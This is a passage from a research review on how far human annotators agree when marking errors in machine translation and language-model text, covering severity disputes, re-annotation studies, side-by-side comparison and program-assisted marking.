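This makes the steady agreement on mistranslations and omissions in the Croatian and Chinese studies harder to interpret. It may mean that fluent text doesn't conceal such errors, but kappa could also have stayed steady if both annotators found the obvious errors and missed the same subtle ones. The human translation on their screens should have helped them catch many of the subtle errors, but their agreement doesn't measure how many they both missed.

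## Are the errors that remain more open to dispute?

Two annotators who have both noticed a passage may still disagree about whether it is wrong. Klubička and colleagues leaned towards this explanation for their neural system, because its error labels seemed to depend more on interpretation than on objective truth. Annotators agree less about some kinds of error than others, and awkward phrasing is among the kinds they agree about least. There is much less evidence that better systems leave a larger share of such errors, and a rough estimate suggests that a larger share would barely affect agreement.

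### What could settle a disagreement?

If the German notice says that the pharmacy closes at twelve and the translation says two, anyone can point to the number in the German, and an annotator who had accepted the translation would have to agree that it is wrong.

Now suppose the notice ends "Wir bitten um Ihr Verständnis", literally "We ask for your understanding", and the machine translates this as "Thanks for bearing with us". One annotator marks this as too chatty for a pharmacy. Another thinks it is what an English shop would put on its door. The German doesn't settle which of them is right. A client's request for formal English would have settled it, but without one each annotator relies on their own taste.

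An error is "grounded in objective truth", in this sense, if both annotators accept something other than their own preference as decisive, such as the source text, a rule of grammar or the client's instructions. This distinction is different from the one between accuracy and fluency. A Croatian noun in the wrong case is a fluency error, but annotators can check it against a rule. And an omission is not always an accuracy error. The instructions in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* include an English passage that mentions "gene-environment interaction" twice, and tell annotators to accept a Russian version that mentions it once, because the repetition would read badly.

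Annotation schemes differ in how much they leave to the annotator's taste. Under ESA, annotators mark a minor error where style, grammar or word choice could be better, which is true of most sentences. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* introduces the RATE scheme, which has five severity levels. The lowest is for negligible or arguable errors, including those that some translators would not call mistakes.

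Thirteen professional translators used RATE on English-to-Russian translations produced in 2024 by seven leading machine systems and one human. They marked 4.66 errors per segment and put only 0.33 of them, about 7%, at the lowest level, so they seldom thought their own marks were debatable. But two annotators can each be quite sure and still disagree about whether something is an error.

The same data show some sign that the remaining errors are more open to dispute. A second group, less specialised but still carefully selected, marked the same translations under ESA. The professionals marked 40% more errors than this group and took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment, yet they did not mark 35% of the errors that the second group found. They probably noticed many of these passages and saw nothing wrong with them, but nobody asked them to confirm this.

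### Major and minor errors

Almaghout and colleagues measured how well human annotators' error spans matched in three collections of translations. They first counted any overlap as a match, then only overlaps where both annotators had chosen the same severity. They also measured agreement on which segments contained no errors. All the figures are F1 scores.

| | Any severity | Major | Minor | No error |
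|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, MQM, 2 language pairs | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| WMT 2025, ESA, 14 language pairs | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Web pages, MQM, 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

In both WMT collections, annotators agreed less about minor errors than about major ones, as measured by F1. F1 tends to be lower for rarer errors, but minor errors were more common than major ones in all three collections, so rarity does not explain the WMT result. Rarity may help explain why major errors had the lower F1 on the web pages.

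In these figures, annotators who mark the same words but choose different severities count as disagreeing. If overlapping marks always had the same severity, the "any severity" figure would lie between the major and minor ones, but it is higher than both in every row. The gap implies that roughly a quarter to a third of the overlapping marks from 2023 differed in severity, and about two fifths to a half of those from 2025. So in many of these disagreements, both annotators accepted that there was an error but disagreed about how serious it was.

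*Beyond Prompts* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a severe error as found if annotators marked it at any severity. Human annotators found 65.3% of the errors that the reference annotations placed in the top two levels of severity, but only 46.8% of all errors. If 37% of the errors were severe, as in the Russian data, the annotators found about 36% of the milder ones. Annotators seem to agree less about mild errors, but mild errors are also easier to overlook, and an annotator who left one unmarked may have missed it or may have seen it and not considered it an error.

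The lowest figure, 0.10 for error-free segments in 2023, is the closest to what someone judging an excellent system would face. Almaghout and colleagues attribute it to disagreement about minor errors and to the length of the texts, whose English sources averaged 144 words. Length alone can greatly reduce agreement. Suppose a flawless passage has ten sentences, and an annotator has a 10% chance of objecting to each one. The annotator will leave the whole passage unmarked only 35% of the time, and two independent annotators will both do so only 12% of the time. Both would leave a single sentence unmarked 81% of the time.

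The 2025 figure is much higher, probably in part because ESA annotators tend to mark fewer errors and so leave more segments clean. Neither figure is much evidence of how debatable the errors were without a count of the clean segments.

### Which kinds of error do annotators agree about?

Almaghout and colleagues also calculated F1 for each category in the two MQM collections, counting a match only if both annotators chose the same category. This is a selection, in order of frequency at WMT:

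| | WMT 2023 | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Mistranslation had a higher F1 than awkward style, as one would expect if matters of taste cause more disagreement. But mistranslation is also the most common category, which tends to raise its F1. The zero for register may reflect its rarity as much as any difficulty in judging tone. Omissions are a better comparison with awkward style, because they were rarer in both collections yet had nearly twice the F1.

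Grammar fits less well, because annotators agreed about it no better than about awkward style, even though grammar has rules. This is possibly because a clumsy construction can go under either heading. Labels can also change with the conditions of annotation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators saw two translations side by side, and for Chinese to English they moved some errors from style and terminology to accuracy. Comparing translations may have shown them that an apparent matter of taste was a wrong meaning.

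F1 can mislead in the opposite direction when annotators mark most of the text as errors. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared two sets of human marks character by character. F1 was 93% for English to Maasai, where annotators often highlighted the whole segment, and 12% for English to Japanese. Two people who each highlighted a random 93% of the characters would also reach about 93%, and the Maasai annotators' quality scores barely correlated. Averaging F1 over segments instead of pooling all the characters raises the Japanese figure to 64%.

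### Agreeing on the error but not on its edges

Lommel and colleagues found that annotators often recognised the same problem but highlighted different words. For example, two annotators marked the same two errors in a sentence machine-translated into Spanish. The first was in "había sido a Eton", which should have used "había ido" ("had gone"). One annotator highlighted "sido" and the other "había sido". The second was the English word order in "primer año estudiante de PPE" ("first-year PPE student"). Only one annotator included "de PPE", which can stand in either of two places in correct Spanish.

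Word order caused the most disagreement of this kind. In the German-to-English translations, annotators disagreed about where a word-order error was in 24.2% of cases, but about whether the sentence contained one in only 8.9%. The Croatian study counted by sentence, so disagreement about location cannot explain its fall in agreement on word order.

*Agree to Disagree* (Popović, 2021) gives the most detailed breakdown. Fifteen students and researchers in computational linguistics marked errors in English user reviews that neural systems had translated into Croatian and Serbian, with two annotators for most sentences. They marked accuracy and comprehension separately. For accuracy, they saw the source and highlighted whatever changed its meaning. For comprehension, they highlighted whatever was hard to understand, without seeing the source. Popović then looked for the linguistic reason each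 word was marked and measured how much the annotators' markings overlapped, using a formula equivalent to word-level F1.

| Cause of the error | Accuracy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Word left in English | 84% | 84% |
| Mistranslation | 84% | 78% |
| Wrong case | 78% | 82% |
| Negation | 63% | 65% |
| Word order | 60% | 64% |
| Omission | 35% | 20% |
| No identifiable cause | 20% | 28% |
| All marked words | 59% | 57% |

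Low overlap between annotators' marks does not mean that an error is debatable, as in the case of negation. A lost "not" greatly changes the meaning of a sentence, but its effects can spread over many words, and annotators highlight different ones. In a German example, "women are misdiagnosed" was mistranslated as "Frauen werden diagnostiziert" ("women are diagnosed"). An annotator could highlight the verb, insert a mark for the missing part, or do both. Popović calls such differences inherently subjective, but they concern where to mark the error rather than whether there is one.

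The marked words with no identifiable cause are more likely to reflect real dispute. Some reflected an annotator's stylistic preferences, while others were correct words that the annotator had highlighted along with a nearby error. They made up about 25% of the words marked for accuracy and 38% of those marked for comprehension. Without them, overlap would rise from 59% to about 73% for accuracy and from 57% to about 74% for comprehension. Popović does not say how many were of each kind, so 25% and 38% are upper limits on the share of marked words that stylistic preferences in this group could explain.

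### How instructions change the amount of disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha in Popović's data was 0.61 for accuracy and 0.51 for comprehension. In a third set of annotations, where students had only been told to "highlight the errors" in German translations of TED talks, it was 0.20. The German set has only 11 sentences with several annotators, and Popović treats it as too small for conclusions. The instructions also excluded omissions and word order errors, but some annotators marked word order anyway.

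A passage can even count as an error under one criterion but not under another. Neural systems occasionally produce text that has nothing to do with the source. Annotators judging accuracy mostly agreed that such passages were errors, with an overlap of 86%. Those judging comprehension had an overlap of zero, because one found the invented text understandable and another sensed that something was wrong. There were very few of these passages, so the zero is weak evidence.

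The near-perfect agreement on Egyptian Arabic at WMT in 2025 also came from an instruction to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety of Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues gave four language models the same instruction, but the models scored translations in Modern Standard Arabic highly because the meaning was right, and alpha between the models and the humans was negative. Without the instruction, human readers would also have found little to object to in those translations.

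Lavie and colleagues found something similar when they used one annotator's scores to predict which translations another had scored below 10 out of 100. F1 was 98% for Egyptian Arabic and 86% for Serbian, where some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. It was 13% for Russian, which did not have this problem. Annotators can easily agree on whether a text is in Cyrillic, although very low scores may also have been rarer in Russian, which would lower F1.

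For 2026, the WMT organisers considered adding instructions about formal or informal tone, glossaries and style to the texts that systems translate. If the instructions asked for a formal tone, annotators could much more easily call "Thanks for bearing with us" an error, though they could still disagree about how formal the translation must be. Better translation therefore need not lead to more disputes if the instructions also become more precise.

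### Noise or real differences in judgement?

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise that clearer instructions and better training could remove. Popović cites a 2021 paper by Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, who blame at least part of it on incompletely specified tasks. The low overlap for omissions supports them, because annotators marked omissions in different ways that a single line in the guidelines would have fixed. When several words in a row were missing, some annotators inserted one mark for the whole phrase, others one for each word, and others two regardless of how many were missing.

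Others think that much disagreement reflects real differences in how people judge language, often called human label variation. On this view, averaging the disagreement away or training it out of annotators destroys information. Popović reports that Amidei, Piwek and Willis argued in 2019 that agreement coefficients should not be the only test of reliability, because human language naturally varies. Lommel and colleagues likewise assume that no text has a single correct translation, and suggest that dialect, education and personal opinion affect what translators count as an error.

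People who hold this view can object that a rule may produce agreement without better judgements. One review that Popović studied mentioned a game by its full name, *Last Night on Earth*, and by its initials, LNOE. The machine translated the name but not the initials. One annotator preferred the English name and marked the translated one as wrong, while the other preferred the translation and marked the initials. A rule that annotators must mark every translated title would make them agree, but it would not make the second annotator's preference unreasonable.

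One objection is that researchers can be too quick to call a disagreement legitimate. The two annotators who left "Es" unmarked in the Spanish sentence, for example, had missed a definite error rather than expressed a different taste. In the side-by-side study of Chinese-to-English translation, a check of 50 segments from one system found many accuracy errors that annotators had not marked when they saw one translation at a time.

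Asking the same person twice can help separate noise from settled preferences. People would agree with their own earlier answers no more than with other people's if all disagreement were noise, and would nearly always repeat themselves if it all came from settled preferences. The judges who ranked translations for WMT in 2016 fell between these extremes. They agreed with their own earlier answers more than with one another's, but far from perfectly. So their disagreement included a good deal of noise and some lasting differences between judges, though remembering their earlier answers could also have made them more consistent. Error marking may follow the same pattern. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, raters made fewer changes to their own earlier marks than to other people's.

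Each view therefore explains some of the disagreement, but neither explanation depends on the text being fluent. The judges' inconsistency could come from near-ties or tiredness, and their lasting differences could have been just as large ten years earlier, when the translations were clumsy.

### Do better systems leave a larger share of minor errors?

Almaghout and colleagues write that as translation improves, minor errors increasingly distinguish closely ranked systems. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. Disagreement about minor errors would lower agreement on better systems only if minor errors made up a larger share of all errors in those systems, and the difference were large enough to affect overall agreement.

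WMT's overall totals do not show such a rise. Minor errors made up 51% of the spans in the 2026 release. For 2025, figures from Lavie and colleagues imply 45% in one set of annotations and 48% in the other, although they do not say what unit they counted. These totals are a poor test because the languages and texts change from year to year. The organisers chose harder texts for 2025, as Kocmi and colleagues announce in their subtitle, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

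The share also depends on who does the marking. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gives counts per segment from three groups of annotators for the same eight sets of Russian translations:

| | All errors | Major | Minor | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators, ESA | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 66% |
| Selected annotators, ESA | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 50% |
| Professional translators, RATE | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 | 56% |

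The share varies by 16 percentage points although the translations are identical. A change of annotators alone could therefore produce a difference of that size between two years.

Comparisons within a single study are more useful. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined English translations of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. On the easier work, annotators found 5.7 errors per passage, of which 60.6% were minor. On the harder one, which is full of rare names for drugs and ingredients, they found 8.8, of which 39.6% were minor. The translations with fewer errors had a larger share of minor errors, but the difference came from the difficulty of the texts rather than from a better system.

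The RATE data allow a rough comparison between systems. The researchers published two penalty totals for their translations. One gives 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor error, while the other adds up the severities on the five-level scale. Major errors weigh more heavily in the first, so the two totals together indicate the mix. If major errors are equally severe on average for every system, and minor errors likewise, these are the estimates:

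| | Major errors per segment | Minor errors per segment | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best machine systems | 1.3 | 2.4 | 65% |
| Three weakest machine systems | 2.2 | 2.9 | 57% |

The share of errors that are minor does rise with quality here, but only by about 8 percentage points. If agreement for every system matched the 2023 F1 values, 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones, the average over all errors would be 0.38 for the weakest systems and 0.37 for the best. With the detection rates from *Beyond Prompts*, the share of errors that annotators find would be about 2 percentage points lower for the best systems than for the weakest. Even a change from only major errors to only minor ones would lower F1 by just 0.12.

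The better systems also leave fewer minor errors, 2.4 per segment compared with 2.9. Annotators therefore have fewer of them to argue about, even though they make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The change in error types in the Croatian study counts against this explanation. Fluency errors accounted for 63% of the words marked in the phrase-based output but only 41% in the neural output, because the neural system had removed far more fluency errors than accuracy errors. A larger share of the remaining errors therefore concerned meaning, which the annotators could check against the English. If agreement on each type had stayed the same, this shift should have raised overall agreement slightly.

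A change in the mix of severities or broad error types is therefore not enough. If the remaining errors are more debatable, annotators must find errors of the *same* kind harder to agree on as the output improves. For example, an odd word order that is plainly wrong in a garbled sentence might be merely unusual in a good one. Agreement on word order fell in the Croatian and Chinese studies, which would fit this explanation, though the Croatian result rests on very few marks.

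## Does agreement recover when annotators get a second look or better conditions?

A second look should resolve disagreements caused by missed errors but not real differences of judgment. Researchers at Google tested roughly this with professional translators. Several other studies changed the annotation conditions, for example by showing annotators two translations at once or suggestions from a program. Agreement usually rose, but annotators who see the same suggestions can agree more without judging more accurately.

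### Reviewing a colleague's marks

For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Parker Riley and colleagues used news translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. The data included 16 English versions of 247 Chinese segments and 13 German versions of 100 English segments, and one version in each set was a human translation. Three professional translators had already marked the errors in each document. In a second round, one of the three, picked at random, reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. All three could delete, change or add marks, and the researchers did not tell them whose marks they were reviewing.

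The table gives each action as a percentage of the marks that were already there.

| | Chinese to English: own marks | Chinese to English: colleague's marks | English to German: own marks | English to German: colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| Changed | 7.8 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Kept as they were | 81.3 | 61.9 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| New marks added | 30.1 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 54.6 |

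A mark draws attention to a passage, so a translator who deletes a colleague's mark has probably looked at the passage and found nothing wrong. Translators deleted about a quarter of a colleague's marks in one language pair and a fifth in the other. But they also deleted a tenth of their own marks, so some deletions were changes of mind or corrected slips rather than lasting disagreements.

The marks that translators added to their own work are the best evidence of missed errors. The same person read the same translation twice, so a difference in taste between two people can't explain why they found 30% or 41% more errors. Some may have added marks only because a review seems to call for changes. The additions to a colleague's marks are harder to interpret because the reviewers had marked the same documents themselves in the first round. Many of these additions may be errors that they had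 already found and the colleague had not.

Reviewers who leave a mark in place may not agree with it. To measure this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. In each segment, they marked one or two random words that none of the three translators had objected to as a major error. Reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 24.8% in the English-to-German one. They changed another 4.9% and 4.4% without deleting them. A few careless reviewers account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 8.8% and 13.5%, but one kept 78.8%.

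### How much of the disagreement came from missed errors?

The researchers don't report how often translators accepted a colleague's mark that they had not made themselves, but we can estimate it. Suppose a reviewer's own first-round marks had matched 51 of every 100 marks by a colleague, in line with Almaghout and colleagues' span F1 of 0.51 for human marks from the same year's WMT evaluation. If these matching marks survived review at the same rate as reviewers' own marks, about 45 of the 51 remained in Chinese to English. About 75 of the 100 survived overall, so reviewers would have accepted about 29 of the 49 marks that were new to them, or 60%. The same calculation gives 68% for English to German.

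Some of these marks survived only because the reviewer did not bother to delete them. If reviewers were as passive about real marks they disagreed with as they were about the planted ones, the shares they actually accepted fall to 51% and 55%. So about half of the marks made by only one translator were errors the other had missed, and about half were in dispute. For a first-round overlap between 40% and 60%, the missed share ranges from 43% to 60%. It could be even lower, because a plausible mark is harder to reject than a random one.

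The marks that translators added to their own work suggest that missed errors explain a larger share of the mismatches. If translators read as thoroughly the second time and kept the same standards, the number of new marks divided by the number of old ones equals the share of errors they missed the first time. That share is 30% for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. About 49% of a colleague's marks had no match, so missed errors would account for roughly three fifths of the mismatches in Chinese to English and five sixths in English to German. These figures are probably too high if the errors a colleague noticed were easier to spot than average, and too low if translators read less carefully the second time.

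Missed errors therefore seem to have caused about half or more of the disagreement. Riley and colleagues pooled all the systems, so their results do not show that fluency caused the misses. If fluent text hides errors, translators reviewing their own marks should have added proportionally more marks for the best systems than for the weakest.

### Agreement after the review

The random assignment also allowed a fair test of whether reviewing raises agreement. One translator reviewed their own marks, while the other two swapped theirs. The first translator never saw the other two's marks, so neither side could copy from the other. The ranges below cover the comparisons between the first translator and each of the other two.

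| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Character F1, Chinese to English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Character F1, English to German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Same verdict on which translation is better, Chinese to English | 0.53–0.54 | 0.57 |
| Same verdict on which translation is better, English to German | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Part of the rise in F1 comes from chance, since people who mark more text overlap more. But the translators also agreed more often about whether one of two translations was better or the two were equal. Riley and colleagues conclude that reviewing improves the annotations.

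Agreement improved only modestly, and F1 was still below 0.40 after two rounds. This measure gives no credit for characters that only one translator highlighted and half credit where they chose different severities, so some of the remaining disagreement is about how far an error extends or how serious it is. The rest must come from errors that translators missed in both rounds or disputes that the review didn't resolve. Discussion might have resolved some of these, as it apparently did for Ye and Toral's annotators, but it would also have given the translators shared conventions.

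### Two translations side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Yixiao Song and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in translations shown one at a time and side by side in pairs. The same three translators marked each document both ways. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the three agreed on which translation in a pair was better, based on the errors each had marked.

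| | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, all pairs | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Chinese to English, two best systems | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| English to German, all pairs | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| English to German, two best systems | 0.12 | 0.26 |

One of the few results that bear directly on quality concerns the two best systems, as picked by an automatic measure. Translators agreed least about this pair when they saw one translation at a time, and their agreement rose more than average when they saw both. We would expect this if errors in good translations are hard to notice and comparison makes them easier to see. But there is only one such pair for each language direction, judged on 220 segments in one and 104 in the other. Good translations also contain few errors, so a single stray mark can decide which of two is better.

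Song and colleagues found stronger evidence of missed errors by looking at wording that two translations of the same segment shared. They took the errors a translator had marked in the shared wording of at least one translation and counted how many the translator had marked in both. For the pairs that later appeared side by side, the share was only 27% in Chinese to English and 45% in English to German when translators saw one translation at a time. A translator's settled preferences can't explain so much inconsistency, though the same words may sometimes have been acceptable in one translation and wrong in the other.

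When translators saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Translators could copy marks, including doubtful ones, from one column to the other. However, consistency also rose between translations that never appeared on screen together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Copying can't explain that rise, but practice might, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and side-by-side translations in 2024.

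Translators also marked 26% fewer errors in the side-by-side setting for Chinese to English, but 28% more major ones. Minor style errors fell from 3,678 to 1,572, while major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of the change came from relabelling, but translators also seem to have dropped some debatable objections and found additional serious mistakes. In English to German, the total fell by only 5%, yet agreement rose more than in Chinese to English, so agreement can improve without a large change in the number of marks.

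*Beyond Prompts* compares several groups of annotators with professional linguists on English-to-Russian data, which helps to separate missed errors from disputed ones. The table gives each group's recall and precision as percentages, with the linguists' marks taken as correct.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators without translation training, one translation at a time | 31.8 | 46.4 |
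| Annotators without translation training, side by side | 39.3 | 47.1 |
| Another professional linguist, side by side | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| WMT's annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 |

With side-by-side comparison, untrained annotators found more of the errors the linguists had marked, and their own marks were about as likely as before to match a linguist's. This is consistent with the comparison helping people notice errors without changing what they count as one. The linguists also compared side by side, so some of the gain may come from using the same method.

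WMT's annotators overlooked or accepted about seven eighths of the errors that the linguists marked, but the linguists agreed with most of the errors the annotators did mark. Most of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about errors that the annotators left unmarked. The linguists also disagreed a great deal with each other, as fewer than half of one linguist's marks matched another's, even with specialist training and a second translation on screen.

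Zouhar and colleagues got a less clear result when they tested Contrastive ESA on English-to-Japanese translations. With one translation on screen, two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20.0 points out of 100 on average. With three on screen, the difference fell to 17.0, but annotators marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The closer agreement therefore does not seem to come from annotators noticing errors they had missed. The average scores of the best and worst systems also moved closer together, from 22 points apart to 19, and annotators' scores will differ less when scores vary less overall. With four translations on screen, the difference between annotators rose to 19.0.

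A smaller experiment in the same study kept one translation on screen and changed only the instructions and the interface, adding a detailed tutorial and a scale that described each range of scores. The gap between annotators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and the number of errors they marked rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment. The changes probably made annotators more thorough, or at least gave them a clearer idea of what to look for.

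### Starting from a program's marks

Annotators can also start from likely errors marked by a program. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a program built on the language model GPT-4 marked likely errors in German translations of English texts. Professional translators corrected these marks and then scored each translation. The paper compares the results with ordinary ESA, measuring agreement by rank correlation.

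| | Ordinary ESA | Starting from the program's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Agreement on the scores people gave | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement on scores calculated from the marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Agreement with one's own scores two months earlier | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Planted errors that annotators marked | 56% | 71% |

The program alone marked 1.51 errors per segment, so the translators' final marks were largely the program's. The researchers therefore attribute the rise in agreement from 0.327 to 0.671 to the shared starting point. They give more weight to the translators' own scores, which also agreed more. But the translators had just seen the same suggestions when they chose those scores, so a wrong suggestion could push two of them in the same direction.

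The planted errors are better evidence about judgement. The researchers replaced a few words with nonsense and made sure that the program had not marked them. Translators with the program's help still caught more of these errors than translators without it, so the suggestions had not made them stop looking. But they rated the damaged version below the intact one in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators without help.

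Under ordinary ESA, translators agreed with their own earlier scores less than with one another's, which suggests that the disagreement comes more from noise than from lasting differences in taste. The comparison is rough because only about 30% of the annotators repeated their work.

The Japanese data instead suggest that annotators have different standards. When an annotator scored the same translation twice in one task, with one translation on screen at a time, the two scores differed by 9.7 points, about half the gap between two annotators. However, some annotators may have remembered their first score, which would make the difference smaller.

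Riley and colleagues reduced the problem of shared hints by giving translators marks from two programs and comparing their results with marks by other translators who had started from human marks. Measured against translators who had swapped marks, character F1 was 0.38 with a program's help and 0.33 without it in Chinese to English, and 0.43 and 0.37 in English to German. Measured against translators who had reviewed their own marks, F1 did not change in Chinese to English and rose from 0.38 to 0.40 in English to German. So a program's marks can bring people closer to a careful human reading, but the gain is much smaller than the rise in agreement among people who all start from the same suggestions. Even this comparison isn't fully independent, because some of the translators had reviewed a program's marks on the same documents in a separate task.

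### Expertise, error marking and context

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators on news, based on scores from bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) tested that claim with a different procedure in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked a human translation, Microsoft's translation and Google's, and all five saw the sentences in their original order. Kappa was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers, and no pair of researchers agreed as well as the professionals did.

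The professionals also saw a wider gap between the human translation and Microsoft's, and only their rankings showed a significant difference between the two. They worked independently, so shared hints can't explain their agreement. It probably reflects better judgement, assuming the human translation really was better. Toral and colleagues suggest that people without training disregard subtle differences, but the rankings don't show whether they missed these differences or noticed them and didn't mind. The professionals' agreement figure also comes from a single pair of people.

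Freitag and colleagues compared two ways for professional translators to rate translations. One group of six marked errors under MQM, and another group of six scored each segment from 0 to 6. For English to German, average agreement between two translators was 0.584 with MQM and 0.304 with scores. For Chinese to English, it was 0.412 with MQM and 0.169 with scores. The researchers argue that translators who have to list the errors are less likely to make a rushed judgement from a partial reading.

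This comparison probably overstates how much translators agree when using MQM. Freitag and colleagues sorted the MQM totals into seven bands to match the seven-point scale, and every total above 0 and up to 5 fell into the same band. The machine translations into German averaged between 2 and 3 points, so most segments must have landed in the lowest two bands. A translator who marked one minor error counted as agreeing with another who marked a major one. Both methods also ranked all the human translations above all the machine ones, so the large difference in agreement did not change that result.

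Showing people more context has had mixed effects. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports lower agreement when annotators gave one score to a whole document than when the researchers averaged their scores for its segments. Averaging may explain some of the difference, because it cancels out random errors that remain in a single score. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), Ahrii Kim finds that every sentence contains contextual information but not all of it influences people's judgements.

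Läubli and colleagues show that context can change judgements without making people agree more. When translators judged accuracy by comparing the English with the Chinese, their preference shifted towards the human translation once they saw whole documents, but kappa was 0.14 for single sentences and 0.13 for documents. They still differed over when to call a tie, with one translator declaring none in 50 documents and another declaring 15. When they judged only the English, kappa was 0.13 for sentences and 0.32 for documents, and the researchers attribute the higher figure to a more uniform use of ties.

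## Does the pattern hold for other text written by language models?

Outside translation, researchers seldom report agreement separately for weaker and stronger models. In a 2021 study that did, readers guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text, and they agreed less when the model was stronger. Later studies show no clear link between agreement and the quality of the model. People agree readily when they can check an answer or when the outputs differ a lot in quality, and much less when they have to choose between two good outputs.

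### Guessing who wrote a text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers could tell human writing from that of two language models, GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3. Each of 780 crowd workers read five stories, news articles or recipes, some by people and some by one of the models. They rated each text on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The researchers then reduced these ratings to two answers, human or machine.

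| | GPT-2: correct answers | GPT-2: alpha | GPT-3: correct answers | GPT-3: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 0.10 | 48% | 0.03 |
| News | 57% | 0.09 | 51% | 0.05 |
| Recipes | 55% | 0.03 | 50% | 0.00 |

Agreement was lower for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 in all three kinds of text, but it was already close to zero for GPT-2. Readers who can't tell machine text from human text have to guess, and guesses agree only by chance. If readers judge independently and are right 62% of the time, the formula relating kappa to sensitivity and specificity gives a kappa of about 0.06. The fall in alpha therefore mostly reflects the fall in correct answers.

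Guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task from marking its errors, because a reader can find many faults in a text and still think that a person wrote it. Some readers took spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others took them as a sign of a machine. When Clark and colleagues classified the remarks in 150 explanations, 47% were about form, such as grammar or style, and only 25% were about meaning. This is relevant to missed errors, because readers who look mainly at form will find little wrong with a fluent text, even if its claims are false. Practising on three texts with explained answers raised the share of correct guesses for GPT-3 to about 55%, with the largest gain on stories.

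### Marking errors in news paragraphs

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, used a method much closer to that of the translation studies. They gave trained crowd workers the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph that continued it. The paragraph came from the original article or from one of four models: two sizes of GPT-2, the news-trained model Grover, and GPT-3. Ten workers marked each paragraph without knowing its source.

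The workers marked an average of 4.6 passages per paragraph for the smallest GPT-2, 3.8 for the larger one, 3.0 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for the original articles. These counts include technical jargon and claims that a reader would have to look up, which are not errors. The researchers could have calculated agreement for each model, but they pooled all the texts and reported it by type of error. Here are six of the eight types:

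| | Alpha | Marked words that at least two workers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Strays from the opening sentence | 0.71 | 61% |
| Incoherent | 0.73 | 49% |
| Grammar and usage | 0.72 | 30% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 0.99 | 30% |
| Contradicts common sense | 0.88 | 20% |
| Contradicts known facts | 0.98 | 12% |

The two measures give almost opposite rankings. Dou and colleagues warn that alpha may be deceptively high for rare errors such as wrong arithmetic. They calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results. If paragraphs with no marks of a given type counted as perfect agreement, they would have pushed the average towards 1, much as empty categories inflated some kappas in the Irish translation study.

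The right-hand column is more informative, though it favours long errors, because long marks overlap more easily. Most of the extra errors in the smallest model's paragraphs were incoherent or off-topic passages, which had the most overlap. Agreement could therefore be lower for better models because these obvious errors become rarer, even if each remaining error is no harder to judge. The annotations are public, so other researchers could calculate agreement for each combination of model and error type.

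Annotators of other text written by language models seem to miss some errors and disagree about others, but the evidence doesn't show that fluency affects either. In pilot studies, each worker had only a low to moderate chance of finding any given error, but most of the errors they marked were real problems. This suggests that many disagreements arose because workers overlooked errors. Alpha for grammar also rose from 0.56 to 0.72 when the researchers excluded the mildest errors, so some disagreement was probably about whether a small fault counts as an error.

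### Choosing the better of two answers

Developers often compare and train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Agreement on these choices can differ from agreement on scores for single answers. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowd workers judged how well replies about vaccines suited a particular reader. They agreed on 57.3% of choices between two replies, but on 44.2% of judgements when they scored one reply at a time.

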